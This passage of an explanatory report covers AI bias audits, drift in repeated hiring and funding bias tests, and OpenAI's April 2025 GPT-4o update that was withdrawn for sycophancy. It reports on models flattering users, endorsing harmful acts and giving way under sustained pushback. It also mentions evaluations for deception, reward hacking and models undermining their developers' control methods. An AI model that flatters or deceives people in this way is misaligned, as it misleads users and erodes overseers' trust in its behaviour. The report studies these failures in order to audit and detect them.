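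Neither calculation is always correct. A refusal may do no harm, and could even help, if a recruiter then reads the résumé, but it is a rejection if the software moves on to the next applicant. An auditor has to know what happens after a refusal, which depends on the employer's system as well as the model.

The name-change studies handled refusals differently. Gerszberg and colleagues resubmitted any prompt that content moderation had blocked until they got an answer, though a real applicant might get only one try. Resubmitting filled almost every gap, but Google's filter kept blocking one healthcare résumé, which they left out of the Gemini test. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi divided the number of times a model chose Ms. X by the number of times it chose either candidate, so the rate excluded answers that chose neither. These were 6% of Llama 3.1's answers, a figure they reported separately,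 as Staab and colleagues did with refusals in their study.

Vladimirova and colleagues want auditors to treat refusals as a separate fairness outcome and report them for each group. They cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that refusal rates differed by gender, nationality and religion. Their own experiment does not support this concern, because Qwen refused only 2 of the 3,200 requests. However, the requests were all fairly harmless, and the model ran without the extra filters a commercial product may have.

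### Fairness Cards

To make audits comparable, Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard form called a Fairness Card. Anyone who claims that a generative model is fair, or fairer than before, would have to fill in at least these fields:

- the version of the model, and how the served system differs from it
- the intended use, and uses that the test doesn't cover
- the kinds of harm tested
- the groups compared, including combinations such as Muslim women
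- the prompt families, wordings, temperature, number of runs and treatment of refusals
- the measures and pass marks, with reasons
- any steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects
- plans for monitoring after release

The card for the Qwen experiment reports the worst group's rate in each family, so a reader can compare 23% for stories with 4% for HR memos. A company selling a chatbot would need a fuller card than a researcher testing a single model, because the company's instructions and filters also affect what users get.

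A card would have exposed the audit with the random scores, since it has to state where the data came from. It would also let a second auditor repeat a test exactly. But it doesn't determine which prompts to use. A company could try 20 prompt families, publish a card for the four that passed and fill in every field truthfully. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that companies could game the cards this way, and that a card can't make an audit repeatable if the provider changes the model without notice.

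New York's experience is a reason for caution about relying on disclosure alone. Its law requires employers to publish audit results under threat of fines, yet *Null Compliance* found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit. An even smaller share of companies would probably fill in a voluntary card, unless large customers refused to buy without one.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

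Some researchers doubt that an audit could ever certify a general-purpose model as fair. Vladimirova and colleagues attribute this view to *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Anthis and colleagues. As Vladimirova and colleagues summarize it, ideas of fairness can conflict, and uses differ so much that there may be no single fair model in the abstract. For example, a model that assesses engineers should ignore religion, but one that plans meals for a Muslim user during Ramadan should take it into account. A test that rewards identical treatment would penalize the meal planner for being helpful.

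This argument is strong against a general certificate but much weaker against an audit of one use, because the use determines which differences are acceptable. In hiring, the law and the job description settle much of that.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* that impact ratios can be calculated once the model's use is fixed. They had each model score the match between applicant and job in about 10,000 real pairs, then selected applicants by comparing their scores with the model's median. The table gives the lowest impact ratio for each way of grouping the applicants.

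| Model | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score is a narrow model made by Eightfold, the company that employs the researchers and supplied the data, so its lead over the language models needs independent confirmation. The language models are also out of date, but anyone with the same data could repeat the calculation on a newer one.

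The researchers removed names and other personal details from the résumés before giving them to any model, so a name-change test on this system would have found no bias. Yet GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian applicants and 59% of Native American and Alaska Native applicants. The gap might reflect real differences in experience, or clues to race such as the college an applicant attended. An auditor needs both a name-change test and an impact ratio because they measure different things.

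A score gives an auditor the count that the formula needs, but an employer may also want written assessments. The auditor could measure how these affect recruiters' decisions. The auditor would generate assessments of the same résumés under men's and women's names, remove the names and pronouns from the assessments, and ask recruiters whether they would interview each candidate. An assessment's selection rate would be the share of recruiters who say yes.

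This would be affordable. If the true rates were 40% and 30%, an auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 350

assessments per group. At five minutes each, recruiters would need about 60 hours to read all 700. The result would hold for one kind of job, one prompt and one version of the model, and the auditor would have to repeat the test if the employer or the vendor changed any of them.

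## An audit that went out of date: one bias test repeated over 13 months

New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year. If the hiring tool runs on another company's language model, that company can change the model during that year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one bias test over 13 months to see how long its results would hold.

### The simulated fund

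The test imitates a venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen startups. The model reads a short pitch, then outputs whether it would invest and how much, in euros. In the main pitch, the founder has built a tool for learning languages. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university change between versions.

The names suggest a man or a woman of White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma origin. The universities come in pairs, with one elite university in each: Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. One run of the test takes

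2 genders × 6 origins × 3 names × 2 levels of university × 3 countries × 25 repeats = 5,400 calls.

In September 2025 Facchini tested four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. A year later only one of them was still available in the same way, so Facchini tested it again along with the providers' four newer models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Five weeks later, in October 2026, Facchini had six models each judge six different pitches. The 46 runs took 248,400 calls in total.

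Facchini measured differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' average amounts by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47.

Facchini doesn't claim that this premium is unfair, since an investor might learn something useful from a Harvard degree. The study needed a large effect to follow over time, and the premium was large enough.

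### The preference outlasted the models

Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs that used the language-learning pitch. Across the six pitches in October 2026, which included a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for children's clothes, they got more in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. The difference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36, and the other three all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

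Most of the audited models didn't last as long. Mistral retired its model on 31 May 2026, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Together AI, the hosting company Facchini had used to access DeepSeek-V3.1, had already stopped offering it. GPT-4.1 was still available in September 2026, but OpenAI has since announced that it will shut the model down in January 2027.

Facchini calls this product drift, meaning that the provider removes or replaces the model behind a name. A fund that moves to the successor then has an audit of a model it no longer uses. The table shows the elite premium as d, with the gap in euros in brackets.

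| Provider | Model audited in September 2025 | Successor in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 (€16,950) | 0.34 (€24,987) |
| Google | 0.42 (€32,141) | 0.41 (€21,051) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (€31,421) | 0.77 (€75,055) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (€24,084) | 0.51 (€19,691) |

Mistral's premium more than doubled when measured by d but shrank in euros. The newer model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000, so a smaller gap produced a larger d. An auditor could therefore argue either that the new model was more biased or that it wasn't.

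DeepSeek's premium shifted from how much founders received to whether they were funded. The gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the average amount given to funded founders fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An audit that measured only investment size would have found a large improvement.

Facchini tested the old and new models from Google, DeepSeek and Mistral a year apart, so those comparisons also include anything else the providers changed that year. Both OpenAI models ran on the same day in September 2026. After correction for the number of tests, the difference in premium between the old and new models was significant only for DeepSeek. But taken together, the nine effects the study measured, including gender and origin, differed between the old and new models in every pair.

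### A different result under the same name

A provider can also keep a model but change how it runs, for instance by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. Facchini calls this version drift, and looked for it by requesting the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in both years, with prompts identical to the last character. The October repeat showed how much the results changed in five weeks.

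| Effect in GPT-4.1 (d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French over White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Woman over man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The elite premium moved by 0.10 in a year but only 0.01 in five weeks, which suggests that the yearly change was more than random variation. The premium for women moved about as much in five weeks as in a year, so there is no sign that it drifted. Without the repeat, an auditor could have mistaken its rise for a real change. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found in a different task that conclusions can change because the researcher drew another random sample.

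There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1 changed, but only weak evidence about which effects changed. A joint test of all nine effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). However, the 5,400 answers involve only 36 names, six for each origin. When Facchini adjusted for this and for the number of comparisons, no single effect had changed significantly. The joint result also calls for some caution, because tests of this kind can find differences too readily with so few names.

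One repeat also gives only a rough idea of normal variation. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although its name and settings had not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini therefore treats that model as unstable. Several repeats in the same week would have shown how much each model usually varies.

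Even if GPT-4.1's answers did change, the outputs can't show why. OpenAI could have changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name. Facchini's 2025 records also lack the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so only the saved code shows that the earlier answers came from GPT-4.1.

The premium depended more on which startup was pitched than on which year the test was run. GPT-4.1's premium fell by about a fifth from one September to the next. But the largest premium across the six pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium was slightly negative on one pitch. The pitches always ran in the same order, so timing may explain part of this variation. Still, an auditor who repeats a test with one pitch could learn less than one who tests six pitches once.

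### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation between runs was deliberate, because Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 wherever the provider allowed it. A temperature of 0 wouldn't have removed all the variation, as the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman showed. In that test, the load on the server changed the order in which it added numbers, which changed the rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

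Thinking Machines points out that the server would give the same answers to exactly the same set of requests. But a customer can't see or control what other customers send. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

Auditing at temperature 0 can also distort the gap between groups. Suppose a model funds Harvard founders 90% of the time and Utah founders 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it would always take the likelier option and fund both, so the gap would disappear. If the rates were 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points would become 100. It is better to repeat each request at the temperature customers get. Rounding effects should largely average out over 5,400 calls, but a new safety filter may push many answers in the same direction.

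### When a check must be repeated

New York's one-year deadline stays the same even if the vendor replaces the model. The EU's AI Act ties reassessment more to changes in the system than to the calendar. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, must assess them against the Act's requirements and reassess them after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

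These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Choosing startups to fund isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so these duties wouldn't apply to Facchini's fund. They would apply to a hiring tool built on the same models.

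It isn't always clear whether a new underlying model counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a vendor that upgrades the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update, so the vendor can influence how often it must repeat the assessment by planning for more changes.

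Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. When the first system's vendor recalibrates it within an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June 2026.

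A duty to re-audit after a change works only if someone knows about the change. Facchini read the public documents of the five model providers and Together AI and found dates for retirements and replacements, but mostly not for changes in how a model runs. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can affect the output. A yearly audit would pick up such changes, but possibly many months late. The sensible rule is probably a full audit after every announced change and a small, fixed test every month to look for unannounced ones.

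### Keeping the evidence current

A fund should use a fixed model version where it can, because this prevents the provider from moving it to a newer model as soon as one appears. But GPT-4.1's results changed even though it was a fixed version. Anthropic promises to keep its fixed models the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. A fixed version is also available only until the provider retires it.

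OpenAI and Mistral both have a policy of giving six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave three months for its model in the study. Anthropic states 60 days, and Google states no period for stable versions. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay unchanged. One person classified these documents with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

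Facchini also wants every response to carry a record of the model that produced it. This would help most when a provider replaces one model with another. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the responses showed the switch. However, a model name alone wouldn't reveal version drift. Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the name returned with each answer stayed the same. The record would also need a code that changes whenever the provider alters the filters or other settings, and the auditor would have to trust the provider to update it.

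An organization can avoid most of these problems by running an open model on its own machines. DeepSeek published the weights of V3.1, so a fund with enough hardware could have kept using the audited model after Together AI withdrew it. The fund could also have made the answers repeatable with software like that described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), though *GYROval* reports that such settings reduce processing speed by about a third. Running the model itself is the strongest remedy for the audit, but the fund would need staff to do so, would miss improvements in newer models, and would keep the old model's bias.

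Facchini's other proposal is to audit a whole class of models, because the preference outlasted individual models. A fund could learn from such an audit to expect an elite premium in its next model, but not how large the premium would be. On the language-learning pitch alone, the effect size d ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. A regulator that wants to know whether a bias is below some limit still has to test the model in use.

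### What repetition costs

Facchini doesn't report what the calls cost, but at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a run of 5,400 short questions using 250 tokens each would cost less than $3. Long documents and models that reason before answering cost more. The greater expense is having people read the output. Reading the 700 written assessments in the recruiter test would take about 60 hours, so a vendor that changed its model four times a year would add 240 hours of reading.

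An auditor can use fewer queries by choosing them carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BAFA for models that score texts. The auditor starts with a large set of texts whose correct labels and demographic groups are known, sends a few to the model, and trains two small models to imitate its scores. Both must match the scores received so far, but one makes the difference between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two imitations' scores differ most, and repeats the process until both imitations give nearly the same difference between groups.

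The researchers compared BAFA with random sampling from each group. They scored how well the model ranked texts about each group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and measured the difference between two groups' scores. The table shows how many queries each method needed to reduce its average error to a given level.

| Model | Error | BAFA | Random sampling by group |
|---|---|---|---|
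| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, scoring biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, scoring biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the top row comes from a detector that the researchers deliberately gave a large bias. The fivefold saving on GPT-4.1-mini is a better guide to commercial models. GPT-4.1-mini's actual gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.05 would be of little use. Auditors can apply BAFA to a written assessment only after turning the text into a score.

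Several auditors could also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals or employers each query the same model with their own private records and exchange only counts. They should add up the counts before calculating rates, because averaging their separate results can mislead when each sees a different mix of people. In one simulation, however, two dishonest auditors out of 22 could make an unfair model look fair by inventing counts. The paper's defence gives less weight to an auditor whose new counts don't fit its earlier ones, and it cut the resulting error by up to 78%.

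More queries can't always make up for a lack of access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups, larger auditing networks reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the audited model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries also reduced the error. The audited models were small classifiers with five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

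The result was different when the auditor had to detect a developer who secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the auditing network did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better with access to the model's internals. A fund could measure a model's elite premium through the standard API, but it couldn't tell from those answers alone whether the provider was reporting the model's responses honestly.

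## A chatbot update that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that had done well on most of its pre-release checks. Within days the company withdrew it for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

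OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could tell from early use that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

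### What changed in training

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using several "reward signals", and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update changed ChatGPT's memory, used fresher data and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

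For example, suppose a user with three months' savings wants to quit her job and sell candles, and the model produces two replies.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total, main signal only | Total, 70% main and 30% approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try it at weekends first, because your savings won't last long." | 8 | 5 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| "What a brave idea. Go for it!" | 7 | 9 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

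With the main signal alone, training favours the first reply. With approval added, it favours the second, although nobody set out to reward flattery.

Sycophancy probably begins before models are trained on user approval, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Models that had learned only from text and example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after training on people's preferences. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results are compatible with OpenAI's account, in which user feedback amplified an existing tendency, but they suggest that removing the thumbs-up signal would leave much of that tendency in place.

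### What the checks found

OpenAI described four kinds of check on an update like this one:

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
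| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new version | They seemed to like it |

No release test measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

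OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Why single answers looked acceptable

An auditor of the loan scorecard knows in advance which two kinds of error to count. The auditor might forget to compare older and younger applicants, but the decisions are on file, so anyone can make that comparison later.

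To decide whether praise in a chatbot's reply is a fault, a reviewer has to judge what is being praised as well as the reply. "That's a great plan" is accurate if the plan is good and harmful if it is reckless. It also matters how often the model gives undeserved praise, which is hard to judge from a few replies. Suppose an update raises the share of replies with undeserved praise from 20% to 35%. A tester who reads ten replies from each model would expect to find two from the old model and three or four from the new one, which is too small a difference to be sure of. A careful tester could report little more than that the new model seemed "slightly off". To say more, testers would have to define undeserved praise and count it in a larger sample.

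Users tend to like sycophantic responses, so their ratings can miss this fault, even though ratings seem to let developers find faults without defining them first.

### An experiment on flattery

The best evidence on that point comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts came from three sources:

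- **Advice questions (3,027):** people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper gives a rate 48% higher for the models.
- **Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong (2,000):** the researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had blamed. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
- **Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature (6,560):** the models endorsed 47%.

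A model grader classified the responses, and the rates exclude responses that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers selected posts whose writers the forum had blamed, so 51% overstates the gap between a model and an ordinary reader of the forum. Still, the models cleared about half of these posters.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested the effects of flattery. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had made two versions of the chatbot, one sycophantic, with endorsement rates similar to those of commercial models, and one not.

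| Effect of the sycophantic version | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Making the style warmer or more neutral did not significantly change these effects, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human. The study measured intentions after one reply or conversation, so it can't show whether anyone later failed to apologize.

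Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic replies were rated 9% higher in quality in both the first experiment and the live chat. The live chat was in effect an A/B test of two chatbots, and a company that looked only at ratings and willingness to return would have released the sycophantic one.

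### How later models score

In May 2025, the month after the GPT-4o update, largely the same team published *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for what it calls social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. In its first tests, models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used the benchmark to test four later models through both the API and the chat page. The models replied to 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and a grader checked whether each reply validated the writer, softened criticism, or accepted the writer's description of events.

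A fourth measure needed no grader. The researchers presented each of 1,000 other conflicts twice, once from each side, and allowed the model to answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong. They counted the model as sycophantic when it said that neither writer was in the wrong. The table combines all four measures and is based on about 48,000 responses.

| Model | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|
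| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Most scores were worse on the public chat page than through the API. The reason might be instructions that make a consumer chatbot warmer, but the study couldn't test this. DeepSeek had a large reversal that isn't visible in its combined score. It cleared both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% on the chat page.

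The combined scores aren't failure rates, because a sympathetic reply to someone who behaved badly can be appropriate, as Klem and Peters acknowledge. Clearing both sides of the same dispute is much harder to defend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had newer models by the time the study appeared in November 2026, so it doesn't show how their latest ones behave.

Some evidence suggests that the problem has grown. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of them had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had become worse, including sycophancy.

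In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. All seven systems tested, four of them commercial, gave way more often as the conversation went on. Where a system's written reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded the point. A test that stops after one or two objections would miss many of these failures.

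### Whether a longer list of tests would have been enough

The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025). On that reading, the episode was an ordinary lapse that OpenAI can fix by adding the missing test.

Leaving sycophancy out of the release tests was largely an ordinary mistake, and OpenAI could have avoided it. Researchers had measured the fault at scale in 2022, OpenAI's own rules discouraged it, and staff had discussed it.

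It is less clear that the tests available in April 2025 would have caught this update. Most checked whether a model agreed with a user's stated opinion or gave up a correct answer. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies "You did what's right for you". Such a test would miss this reply because it flatters the user by contradicting them.

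Sycophancy tests can still disagree. Klem and Peters note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on SycEval, which measures whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, but as the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, adds that scores on such tests can change substantially when a user's claim is rephrased as a question. A company could therefore test for sycophancy with one benchmark and still release a model that flatters people in a way the benchmark doesn't cover.

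The larger weakness of the "ordinary lapse" reading is that a test list contains only faults that someone has already named. Sycophancy had a name in 2025, but the next fault of tone or judgement may not. People talking to the model were the only check that picked up sycophancy without a definition of it. The drawback of relying on them is that testers probably find something slightly off in many harmless updates, and OpenAI hasn't said how often. Still, delaying an update for a week to investigate is a small loss compared with releasing a harmful one to 500 million people.

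### Release checks since then

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, including those with personality, deception and false statements, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results were good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, the company had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

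These are mostly checks by OpenAI on its own work. Outside testing concentrated on more dramatic dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside assessments of GPT-5 included long periods of independent work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication.

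On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first "embedded" assessors, who work inside the company:

- **Apollo Research** has six people there for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to control them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
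- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. How a chatbot behaves with the public isn't their main subject. The work of METR and Transluce is the most relevant to the GPT-4o problem because both can look for gaps in OpenAI's tests. Seeing how a model was trained could also help. An assessor who knew in April 2025 that OpenAI had started rewarding the model for thumbs-ups from users would have had a reason to test for flattery.

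The assessors' independence has limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly whether these restrictions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full report.

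Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

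Access to staff matters for faults like this one because the clearest warning about GPT-4o came from the expert testers' impressions. Under Apollo's terms, an assessor who heard such a warning from an employee could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the assessor established it independently. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal.

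## Giving reasons for a refused loan

OpenAI could judge its chatbot update by the chatbot's behavior across many conversations, but a refused borrower wants to know about one decision. The law in both the United States and the EU entitles her to an explanation. Lenders that use complex narrow models often work out the reasons with Shapley values, which divide a score among the model's inputs. Researchers have adapted such methods to language models, but anyone who uses them must first make several choices for which there is no standard.

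### What lenders must tell applicants

A US lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the loan, Regulation B, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, requires it either to state its specific reasons or to tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The regulation also requires the lender to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

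Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name the real factor even if the link to creditworthiness looks odd, as with the age of a car. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

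The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices, one about complex algorithms and one about sample forms, that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because the regulation itself requires them. NCLC (2025), a guide for consumer lawyers, explains how to use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

The main EU ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information didn't match the assessment behind the refusal.

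The Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. A company can't meet this demand by sending a complex formula, and it can't refuse to explain because the process is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

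### Shapley values for three inputs

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a more accurate model that predicts each applicant's chance of default, and refuses anyone above 12%. The applicant with one missed payment, debts at 45% of income and three years in her job gets a prediction of 24%. A reference applicant with no missed payments, low debts and a long-held job gets 4%. The lender wants to divide the 20-percentage-point difference among the three inputs.

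It first runs the model on every mixture of the two applicants:

| Details taken from the refused applicant | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Missed payment | 8% |
| Debts | 10% |
| Time in job | 6% |
| Missed payment and debts | 20% |
| Missed payment and time in job | 10% |
| Debts and time in job | 14% |
| All three | 24% |

Switching to her debts first raises the prediction by 6 points, from 4% to 10%. Switching to them last raises it by 14, from 10% to 24%, because in this model high debts add more risk for someone who has also missed a payment. An input's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across all possible orders. Three inputs have six orders, in which her debts add 6, 6, 8, 12, 14 and 14 points, so their value is 10. The missed payment has a value of 7 and the time in her job 3, so the three values add up to 20.

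In symbols, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain i. The group has |S| inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when those inputs come from the applicant and the rest from the reference. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

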